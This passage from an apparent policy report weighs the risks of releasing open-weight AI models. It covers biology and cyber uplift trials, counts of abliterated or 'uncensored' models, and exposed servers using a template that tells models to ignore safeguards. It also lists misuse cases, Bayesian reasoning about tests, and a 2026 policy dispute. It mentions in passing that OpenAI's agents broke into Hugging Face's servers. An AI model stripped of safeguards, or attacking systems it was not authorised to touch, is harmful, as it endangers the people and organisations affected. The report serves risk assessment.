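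A developer citing such a trial to support a release should therefore look at the upper end of the interval. If the developer would accept a model that makes novices 1.5 times as likely to succeed, but not twice as likely, an interval that reaches 2.62 does not support release, even though the result is not statistically significant. The trial is better evidence against very large effects. It makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

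### Large gains at a computer

A trial published in the same month reached a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them.

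The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of roughly three and a half. The effect is still large, and the interval is well above 1, the odds ratio for no effect.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the same groups scored 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. Experts outscored novices with models on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%. The best model working alone scored 49.2% on that test, so the novices got much less help from the models than they could have.

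The design was looser than the laboratory trial's. Forty-seven participants with technical backgrounds did the long programming tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a condition. The other ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, did all the shorter tests and alternated between working with and without models. Alternating controls for differences between people, but much of the evidence comes from only ten participants. Some participants also had experience of testing language models, which an ordinary novice would lack. Neither weakness seems likely to explain a gap as large as the one in virology.

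### Why the two settings disagree

Both trials used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models do not explain the difference in results. Refusals are also an unlikely explanation, because the laboratory trial found the smaller effect even with safety filters off. In the computer-based trial, about 90% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

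Written questions leave less to the person than laboratory tasks do. A written question already states the problem in the right technical terms, so a novice can give it to a model and copy the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the laboratory, participants had a goal and equipment but no written question, so they had to describe what they saw well enough for the model to help.

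Wrong answers also do more harm in the laboratory than on a written test, because a bad instruction can waste days rather than lose one mark, and novices are the least able to notice it. Hong and colleagues examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often recommended incorrect genetic sequences and materials. People in the model group asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the researchers, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

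Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people who had models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

One result from the computer-based trial suggests the same thing. On a long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and models did not improve performance (53.4% with models, 58.2% without). Models may help novices mostly by finding and explaining information, in which case their advantage would shrink once everyone has the right document. This evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help with it.

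On this reading, the two trials are compatible. Models helped novices work out what to do next, which raised test scores and moved people further through the laboratory steps, but helped much less with getting a difficult procedure to work. High scores on automated biology tests, such as those of the fine-tuned gpt-oss, are therefore poor evidence that novices using the model would succeed in a laboratory.

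The gap may also narrow as people get better at using models. Two fifths of the laboratory participants who had access to models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. But participants who uploaded more images or used the models more heavily were no more successful at growing cells, so extra use alone is unlikely to close the gap.

### The missing trial of a modified model

No published trial appears to have given people a maliciously fine-tuned open-weight model trained with about 10^25 operations. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons since 2023. Most of the studies are small, and the models named in the comparison are mainly closed. The studies include a laboratory study by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence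 of uplift, and a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, which found no significant difference between teams with and without models.

In 2024 Anthropic ran another study that was closer to what an open-weight developer would need. It gave some of its 30 expert participants a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3, which lacked the usual training to refuse, and found no significant uplift. In a later trial, plans by people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group's. According to Zhang and colleagues, results of this kind contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model under stricter safeguards. An open-weight developer could run the same trial with a fine-tuned copy, but it could not respond to a bad result by adding filters.

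The laboratory trial can serve as a rough substitute for a trial of an open-weight model from early 2026. Its participants mostly used models from before August 2025 and had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. In April 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. If Kimi K2.6 is as good at biology as its general score suggests, a trial of it would probably have produced a similar result. This inference does not extend to stronger models released since, or to a version of Kimi K2.6 trained on laboratory problems.

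To measure marginal risk, an open-weight developer would also need a control group that uses the best open-weight model people can already download. Comparing a model with the internet alone measures the uplift from having any model at all. The difference between two good models is probably smaller than the difference between a model and none, so a trial would need even more participants to detect it.

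### Cyberattacks

Recent trials with people are even scarcer for cyberattacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how close a novice with no experience of breaking into systems can come, with AI assistance, to the results of people who attempted a national hacking challenge. It reports signs that assistance lowers the barrier to entry and speeds up progress. Because the study has no randomly assigned control group, it can't separate the AI's effect from the novice's talent and effort.

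Meta's null result from 2024 is weak evidence about current models. Llama 3.1 405B was a chatbot that advised a person, and it failed when Meta had it attempt attacks by itself. GLM-5.3 has since built working browser exploits without human help. When a model can complete the task alone, an automated test measures most of what a novice would gain, and a trial with people adds less than it does in biology. Trials would still be useful for measuring how much more a skilled attacker and a model can do together than either could alone.

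### Novices and skilled users

Most trials use novices because the worry is that models will let many more people attempt an attack. But skilled users may gain more. Hong and colleagues point out that people with relevant knowledge can ask better questions and reject wrong answers. A trial that finds little uplift among novices may therefore miss the people the model helps most.

The number of extra successful attacks depends on how many people try and on how many percentage points the model adds to each person's chance of success. Suppose a model doubles everyone's chance. If 1,000 novices each go from 0.01% to 0.02%, the expected number of successes rises by 0.1. If 20 skilled people each go from 5% to 10%, it rises by 1, ten times as much, although the risk ratio is the same.

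Evidence on skilled users is sparse and mixed. Llama 3.1 405B gave no measurable help to Meta's security experts or its moderately skilled planning teams. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial calls for trials of expert uplift to begin now but expects them to be much harder to run (METR, 2026). Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the task is to design something new. Such trials also need closer oversight, because skilled people working on dangerous problems may produce something dangerous.

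### Slow results and irreversible releases

A trial rarely fits into the time between the end of training and release. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. It cost $1.9 million, about a seventh of the $14 million that might be needed to rent processors for a 10^25-operation training run. METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money.

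A METR researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year, each testing several models, and using the results to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on each new model. The researcher says that adding a model to an existing trial is cheap. But the trial with 153 people already had too few for two groups, and a third group would have left only 51 in each.

The proposal assumes that developers can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. METR says this assumption fails for releases that cannot be rolled back. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the developer of an open-weight model would have to finish the trial before release, perhaps while offering the model only through its own servers, or rely on an earlier trial of a model at least as capable. Waiting would also give the developer time to include a fine-tuned version in the trial.

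### Testing parts of an attack

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to carry out a biological attack, so every trial measures a stand-in for part of one. Steph Guerra of RAND describes the available tests as snapshots. Beyond getting information, an attack involves obtaining materials, building and testing the agent, turning it into a weapon and releasing it.

Meta's planning trial covered most of those stages, but only on paper. Hong and colleagues tested real laboratory work, but they left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require participants to carry them out as one continuous process. Success in the trial would therefore overstate a person's ability to complete the whole process unaided. Participants also had at most 156 hours and could not study at home, so failure could understate what a determined person might do.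 An attacker could keep trying for a year or pay someone for help.

Volunteers also have a legitimate reason to take part. Guerra asks whether a model could motivate someone to cause harm, and a trial that pays people by the hour to complete assigned tasks can't measure that.

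## What can be observed after release

No test before release, including trials with volunteers, goes as far as a real attack. Once the weights are public, other people modify and share the model, and may use it to commit crimes. Some of this activity leaves traces that outsiders can count, though the ones that are easiest to count provide the least information about harm. These traces include modified copies on public websites, downloads, servers open to the internet, forum posts and police investigations.

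### Modified copies

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR. This count excludes models whose refusals were removed in other ways, such as fine-tuning.

In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the number of Hugging Face models that people had fine-tuned to lack safeguards at about 7,000 in November 2025. In October 2026, he put the number of uncensored models at 15,000 in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Both figures rest on keyword searches by the same researcher, so the doubling in 11 months is probably real. That autumn, Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, counted every repository that advertised a model as uncensored or without safeguards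 and found more than 29,000, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

The number of repositories (folders of files on the site) can be more than three times the number of distinct models, because many repositories can hold the same model. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, but only 3,471 held original modified models. Another 8,164 held compressed versions that run on ordinary computers, and the rest held blends of several models or training data.

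Much of the recent growth comes from one free tool, released in late 2025, that automates abliteration. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool's maker told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads (republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). Nobody has audited these figures. The 10a Labs data imply that the tool had produced only about 800 original models by early March, so the maker may also be counting compressed copies.

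Nobody appears to have counted how many modified models derive from ones trained with about 10^25 FLOP. Most modified models are probably far smaller than those. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on laptops and home graphics cards. By the 6ND estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, several times what any developer in this report's compute table disclosed. People do modify larger models, though. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, cites a demonstration on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

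Researchers could count modified models by the training compute of the original model. Hugging Face has a tag in which uploaders record the model they started from, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses it to trace modified models to the originals. Researchers could then match the originals to estimates of training compute. The count would miss models whose uploaders leave the tag blank, but it would at least show whether people modify the models trained with the most compute often or only occasionally.

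### Downloads and applications

*The ATOM Report* counts over 3 billion downloads for about 1,500 prominent open models between November 2023 and March 2026. The 13 million downloads of a single tool equal about 0.4% of that total, although the two figures cover different models and periods. Neither figure is a count of people, because an automated system may download the same file every time it restarts, and a single download can supply a service with thousands of users.

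The total also depends greatly on which models count as uncensored. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 such models by tracing how models and training data on Hugging Face derive from one another. The most popular, with nearly 20 million downloads, was the original Mistral 7B, which its developer had released without moderation. Many people who downloaded it presumably wanted an ordinary model to build on.

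People also have legitimate reasons to use a model that never refuses. Police can use one to simulate attacks, and security researchers can use one to analyse malware. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that nobody should equate "abliterated" with "harmful". He pointed to his company's use of open-weight models after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers.

Applications are better evidence of purpose than downloads, because developers describe what their software is for. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious (designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards). Nine were dedicated malware generators. A language model did the classifying and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the 25% is rough. It also measures what programmers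 built, which may differ from how people used it.

New projects of this kind rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began months before the abliteration tool appeared and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that makes open-weight models easy to install and run. Application builders seem to have responded more to convenience than to the supply of modified models, so the number of uploads is a poor guide to how much those models are used.

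### Servers open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, published by SentinelLABS in January 2026, reports a 293-day search for computers exposed this way, carried out with the internet-scanning company Censys. The search found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. More than a third were seen only once, and 13% accounted for about three quarters of all observations.

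The researchers could sometimes read a server's system prompt, the standing instructions that its operator gives the model. At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard "uncensored" template that tells the model to ignore its safeguards. This is a lower bound on the number of servers set up to avoid safeguards, because the researchers could not read most servers' prompts and an operator who runs an abliterated model does not need the template.

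Press coverage gives a much larger estimate. The Biggish's *175,000 open source AI deployments exposed globally* reports that a quarter of the servers revealed their system prompts and that 7.5% of those enabled harmful activities such as hacking or scams. If both percentages refer to servers, about 3,300 servers, or 1.9% of the total, enabled such activities. SentinelLABS's own account does not give the 7.5% figure or explain how prompts were judged harmful, so the 201 servers are stronger evidence.

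The owner of an open server may also be a victim, since criminals can send their own requests to it while the owner pays for the electricity. Some people are looking for such servers. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes one campaign in which attackers sent simple questions to AI systems to learn which models they ran. Analysts took this to be preparation for later attacks, but it does not show that the attackers used the models for crime.

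The SentinelLABS study mostly documented opportunities for misuse rather than actual misuse. However, the OECD's database of AI incidents includes an AI-generated summary of the study, *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), which states that hackers are exploiting thousands of open models for scams, phishing and other crimes. Anyone who counts entries in such a database as confirmed misuse will overestimate how much misuse there is.

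The study has little bearing on models near 10^25 FLOP. The most common model size on these servers was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most models were heavily compressed. A criminal group with a large model and competent staff would also be unlikely to leave its server open to a public scan.

### Criminal forums and investigated cases

A case is evidence that an open-weight model contributed to an attack only if investigators can identify the model, a real offence took place, and there is some reason to think the model made a difference. Few public cases meet all three conditions.

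In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported the clearest example of a cyberattack using an open-weight model. Attackers had emailed malware to Ukrainian government bodies. The malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and executed the commands it returned to collect information about the computer and copy documents. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. Investigators could identify the model because the malware contained its name and accessed it through Hugging Face's online service. If the attackers had instead used the model on their own machines to write the code beforehand, investigators might have found no trace of it. The commands were also simple enough for a competent programmer to write in advance, so the model may have added little.

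A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used the smaller gpt-oss model. The program turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, which shows that investigators can mistake a demonstration for a crime even when they have the code and know which model it uses.

Services that sell access to uncensored models provide another kind of evidence. Lin and colleagues found 52 such websites and identified the models behind them from network traffic, settings pages and user discussions. Ten of the sites offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also cite reports that WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, ran on GPT-J, an open model with only 6 billion parameters. They traced the models behind an erotic role-play service that reportedly hosted material associated with child sexual abuse to modified versions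 of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The model's contribution is much clearer in that case than in a cyberattack because the model itself produces the content.

On three underground forums, the same researchers found 32 listings related to uncensored models. They also found experienced users teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. These posts show interest and some skill, but sellers may exaggerate and buyers may never use the product.

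The evidence on terrorism is thinner. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an unnamed "uncensored AI" about explosives, but the claim is unverified. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) has documented more than 30 public cases of AI assistance in terrorism or violent extremism. *Guardrails Under Test* adds that these cases involved at least 11 tools in real plots or attacks and were linked to more than 70 deaths, but it does not separate open models from closed ones. Tech Against Terrorism later tested more than 130 models and reported no evidence of use by terrorists or extremists, apart from one extremist chatbot.

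| Case | Open-weight model identified? | Real offence? | Did the model make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware sent to Ukrainian officials | Yes, from the code | Yes | Probably little |
| Ransomware found by ESET | Yes, from the code | No, a research prototype | Not applicable |
| Websites offering help with hacking | Yes, by several methods | No victims traced | Unknown |
| WormGPT | Reported | Marketed to criminals | Unknown |
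| Role-play service | Yes, from user discussions | Reported abuse material | Yes, if the reports are right |
| Pro-ISIS chat room | No | A claim only | Unknown |
| Tech Against Terrorism's 30 or more cases | Not separated from closed models | Yes | Varies by case |

None of the open-weight models named in these cases is known to have taken 10^25 operations to train, so the record so far contains no direct evidence about the misuse of models that large. The table also contains no biological attacks.

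### The visibility gap

CBS News reports that Anthropic used what it learned from the accounts it banned in 2026 to strengthen its safeguards. Developers of open-weight models can rarely do this, because they have no logs of private use.

As a result, closed models are bound to be overrepresented among known cases. Suppose criminals misuse closed and open models 100 times each, and that half of the closed-model cases and 1% of the open-model cases become public with the model identified. The public record then contains 50 cases for closed models and one for open models, although the misuse was equally common.

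The same assumption shows how little can be inferred from silence. If each case independently has a probability d of becoming public, the chance that none of n cases does is

P(no reports) = (1 − d)^n

If each case of misuse had a 50% chance of being detected, there would be only a 3% chance that five cases all went undetected. If the chance of detection were 1%, there would still be a 5% chance that nearly 300 cases all went undetected. The true detection rates are unknown and differ by crime. A successful biological attack would be obvious, but the model that helped plan it might never be identified. A failed attempt might leave no trace.

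Interviews with former members of armed groups are a partial check on the record of misuse because they do not depend on a company's logs. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on conversations with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They described using major frontier systems to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and improve their security. If uncensored open-weight models had been their main tool, the interviews would probably have revealed it. The interviews are weak evidence about other groups and about later years, when open models were better and refusals were easier to remove. But they suggest that monitoring alone does not explain why commercial systems are prominent in the record.

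The gap is also narrower for a very large model, because few people can run one at home. Users of a model the size of Kimi K3 mostly need a hosting company or rented processors. A hosting company could keep logs much as Anthropic does, if it chose to or the law required it. A company that only rents out processors would normally see that a customer was using them, but not what the customer asked the model. *Guardrails Under Test* also warns that a service in a permissive jurisdiction could offer an uncensored frontier model to anyone with an account. Such a service would have logs but little reason to share them.

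### Signals that arrive early and signals that mean something

Tech Against Terrorism found that abliterated versions of popular models, which have had their safeguards removed, go online less than three days after release. The maker of the abliteration tool claims to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes. But nearly every popular model is modified this way, whether or not it is dangerous, so a developer can't use the existence of these copies to tell which releases were mistakes.

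Court cases are much more informative but take much longer to appear. *Guardrails Under Test* calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only offences that led to a charge. By the time a pattern is clear, the weights have spread too widely to be recalled, and attackers may have moved on to a better model.

Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models persist elsewhere, so taking down copies doesn't restore control. Downloads are also concentrated. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 20 providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads of modified models. A developer could therefore watch a few dozen accounts and quickly learn whether its model was popular in modified form, but not what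 anyone did with it.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

Another approach is to predict what the first disaster would look like and then watch for signs of it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI may occur. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

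He thinks the attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. An attack using a well-protected closed model would count against his prediction. To test it, people would have to agree beforehand on what "poor safeguards" means, since any safeguards that failed will look poor after an attack. Investigators would also have to identify the model used, which they have rarely managed to do with open-weight models.

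A second expectation is easier to check, and the result would come before any harm. Casper estimates that open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones, so he thinks one might match the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Evaluators can test this with the exploit tasks and simulated networks they already use. His expectation fits the progress of GLM-5.3, which in October roughly matched the closed models from the spring.

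His broader claim, that any harmful capability AI can have will eventually spread widely, has no date, so it can't be proven wrong. He does say the trends suggest credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. He is less certain about biology and chemistry than about hacking, because there is less open research and there have been no major incidents. He expects a period of disruption from cyberattacks once open models catch up. A rise in attacks after the release of such a model would fit that forecast, but criminals already use closed models for hacking, so investigators would still need to find out which model the attackers used.

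## Using the indicators to decide on release

Evidence that a model has been misused comes too late to inform the decision to release it, so a developer has to rely on earlier indicators, none of which is conclusive. The decision also depends on what the developer compares the model with and how much risk it will accept for the benefits of releasing it.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

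Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for assessing marginal risk, one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat, including who would attempt it, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
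5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to anything new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two cases. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding flaws in software, because attackers had long used automated tools for this, defenders had the same tools, and there was no case they knew of in which open models had helped attackers. They judged the risk to be considerable for sexual images made without consent, because fine-tuned image models let non-experts depict specific people and the images had already harmed real people. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps of the method incomplete.

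The conclusion about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Those assumptions were reasonable in early 2024, but they are harder to make now because GLM-5.3 can build working browser exploits. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* also reports that the security company CrowdStrike found in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The hackers might have managed without the model, but anyone repeating the six steps today would have to explain such cases.

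Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only threats that someone has already thought of.

### A baseline that moves

The second step requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. A developer that compares its model with the best open-weight model already available will often find only a small difference, but these small differences can add up to a large one over many releases.

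Suppose a criminal group using only the internet has a 1% chance of carrying out a certain attack. Each new open-weight model raises that chance by 0.4 percentage points, and developers treat any increase under 0.5 points as acceptable. After twelve releases the chance is 5.8%, although every developer followed the rule.

Margins of error can also hide a steady rise in scores across releases. If each model scores 2 points higher than the last and the margin of error is 3 points, no model scores significantly higher than its predecessor, but ten releases raise the score by 20 points.

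Developers could avoid this with a fixed baseline, comparing every model with what attackers could do on a chosen date and limiting the total increase. In the first example, a limit of 2 points would allow five releases but not a sixth. Kapoor and colleagues leave room for this approach because they accept comparisons with other baselines, including hypothetical ones.

A rule that limits only the total risk added since a fixed date would, once that limit was reached, block every later model. It would block even a model weaker than ten that people can already download, though withholding that model would protect nobody. A developer therefore needs to compare a new model with the latest released models, to see what withholding it would achieve, and with those available at the fixed date, to see how much risk all the releases since then have added together.

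### When equally capable models are already public

If open access to a certain level of capability causes extra harm H each year, and another developer will publish an equal model after t years, withholding prevents at most

H × t

When an equal model is already public, t is zero and withholding the new one prevents no misuse. This is a good argument for publishing if the other model really is equal. Attackers care about what a model can do after fine-tuning, but most published comparisons use unmodified models. A model that runs on cheaper hardware or is easier to customise can also add risk, even if it scores no higher.

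The same argument lowers the benefits of publishing. If attackers can already download something just as good, so can businesses, researchers and defenders.

The argument that withholding a model achieves little because others will release similar ones is weakest when several developers are about to reach the same level, because each can use the others' expected releases to justify its own. Suppose five developers are finishing equally dangerous models, and four of them each independently have an 80% chance of withholding theirs. The chance that all four withhold, leaving the fifth to decide whether such a model becomes public, is 0.8^4, or 41%. If each of the four had only a 20% chance of withholding, that figure would be 0.16%.

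For most of 2026 the second case was closer to reality. That may be changing, since Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. A single release makes more difference when more developers withhold their weights.

### What a pass and a flag are worth

Even with the right baseline, a developer has only a test result, not the truth about the model. Suppose that 10% of models of a certain size are dangerous after fine-tuning. A test catches 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

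| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

About 3.6% of the models that pass are dangerous (30 of 840), compared with about 44% of those the test flags (70 of 160). A model that passes is about a third as likely to be dangerous as it was thought to be before the test. A flagged model is still slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

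In general, if p is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of those that the test catches and f the share of harmless models that it flags, then

chance of danger after a pass = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Nobody knows the true values of p, s and f for open-weight models, so it helps to see how much the answer changes with them. The table holds the false alarm rate at 10%.

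| Share of models that are dangerous | Share of those the test catches | Danger after a pass | Danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 10% | 40% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 30% | 70% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 30% | 40% | 22% | 63% |

The catch rate might fall to 40% if the evaluator tested only the published version, without removing its refusals. The share of dangerous models should rise as models improve, so a developer that interprets a pass on the same test as it did last year will be too confident that its model is safe.

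A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the two tests are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a model that passes both has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, and one that also passes a third such test has a 0.4% chance. Real tests often share errors, however. If a model does badly on two question sets because it refuses to answer, both sets miss the same danger, and the second adds almost no information. A fine-tuning experiment and a trial with people are much more likely to miss different dangers.

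### How much residual risk is acceptable

A 3.6% chance of danger may be trivial or intolerable, depending on the harm. If publishing brings a benefit B, a dangerous model causes a harm H, and q is the chance that the model is dangerous, publishing is worthwhile on average when

q < B ÷ H

B and H both have to be marginal.

| Harm compared with benefit | Highest acceptable chance of danger | After a pass (3.6%) | After a flag (44%) |
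|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | Publish | Publish |
| 10 times | 10% | Publish | Withhold |
| 100 times | 1% | Withhold | Withhold |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Withhold | Withhold |

Passing one test is enough to justify release if the harm is less than 28 times the benefit. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the model would have to pass three independent tests. The same test result can therefore justify publishing a model whose main danger is ordinary fraud and withholding one that might help start a pandemic.

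Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimates both the harms and the benefits of releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He expects that publishing such models would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if nobody published them and closed models had good safeguards. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people.

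He puts that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% increase would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so his total implies either an increase of about 0.33% or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many at least slightly competent people would attempt an attack.

If the dangerous models in the worked example were of this kind, publishing a model that passed the test would cause about 3,600 expected deaths a year, and publishing one that the test flagged would cause about 44,000. Greenblatt values the full 100,000 deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that open weights bring ordinary economic benefits that large.

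He nevertheless thinks the benefits of such releases probably outweigh the harm. He worries most that much more powerful AI systems might escape human control, and he thinks open weights help outside researchers work on preventing this and make the public more aware of the risk. If loss of control would kill all 8.2 billion people, lowering its probability by 1 in 82,000 for each year of open access would offset 100,000 deaths a year.

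The effect is too small to measure, and it could have the opposite sign, since Greenblatt accepts that open weights may speed up general AI research. He advises people who share his main concern not to campaign against these releases, though he does not campaign for them himself.

His figures apply only to models that give amateurs significant help. In 2025 he put the chance that OpenAI's o3 could do so with good elicitation at perhaps 35%. The later laboratory trial, in which novices with mid-2025 models rarely finished, makes that somewhat less likely for models of that generation but is only weak evidence about newer ones. He would also oppose open weights once models could speed up AI research by about half or could copy and sustain themselves without help, and probably once they could speed up the development of new biological weapons.

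### The dispute of July 2026

After the release of Kimi K3, a public dispute arose over whether the benefits of open weights outweigh the harms. US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and on 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter opposing such restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than two dozen companies signed at first, more than 70 had signed within days, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. OpenAI did not sign on the first day, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, but had signed by 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that refused.

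The signatories accept that open weights carry real risks and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that more people can find and fix weaknesses when the weights are public. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

Hugging Face's use of open weights after the attack by OpenAI's agents supports the point about defenders. Yacine Jernite told CNBC that the company contained the attack quickly with GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 had hindered its response. But the case shows a need for a capable model that would not block defensive work, and a closed model with an exception for verified defenders could have met that need if Hugging Face had arranged access before the attack.

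Kapoor and colleagues point out that many studies of how models work need access to the weights, that results become impossible to reproduce when developers retire closed models, and that safety filters block some legitimate research. Some research, such as studying where a model's biases come from, also requires the training data. Hospitals and banks can run an open-weight model without sending private data to anyone else.

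In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei rejects a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argues that forbidding legitimate US businesses to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be among those businesses. He proposes tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He admits that the tests would need to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

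Amodei disagrees with the signatories about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He expects it to help attackers more in biology, because a model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Software can be more favourable to defenders, who can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it. The signatories' best evidence comes from cybersecurity and Amodei's best argument comes from biology, so a developer could accept both and apply a stricter standard to biology.

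Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia and the cloud companies sell the computing power that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The deeper disagreement is over whether developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it, or others must show that it has caused harm before release is restricted. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. If the standard were demonstrated harm, a developer could publish the flagged model in the worked example, because it has not hurt anyone yet. That is a poor standard for open weights, because investigators rarely learn which model an attacker used and developers cannot recall the weights once they are released. A strict standard of demonstrated safety would block even the model that passed,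 since a 3.6% chance of danger remains. No capable model will ever meet such a standard unless it specifies an acceptable level of risk.

### Rules and company policies

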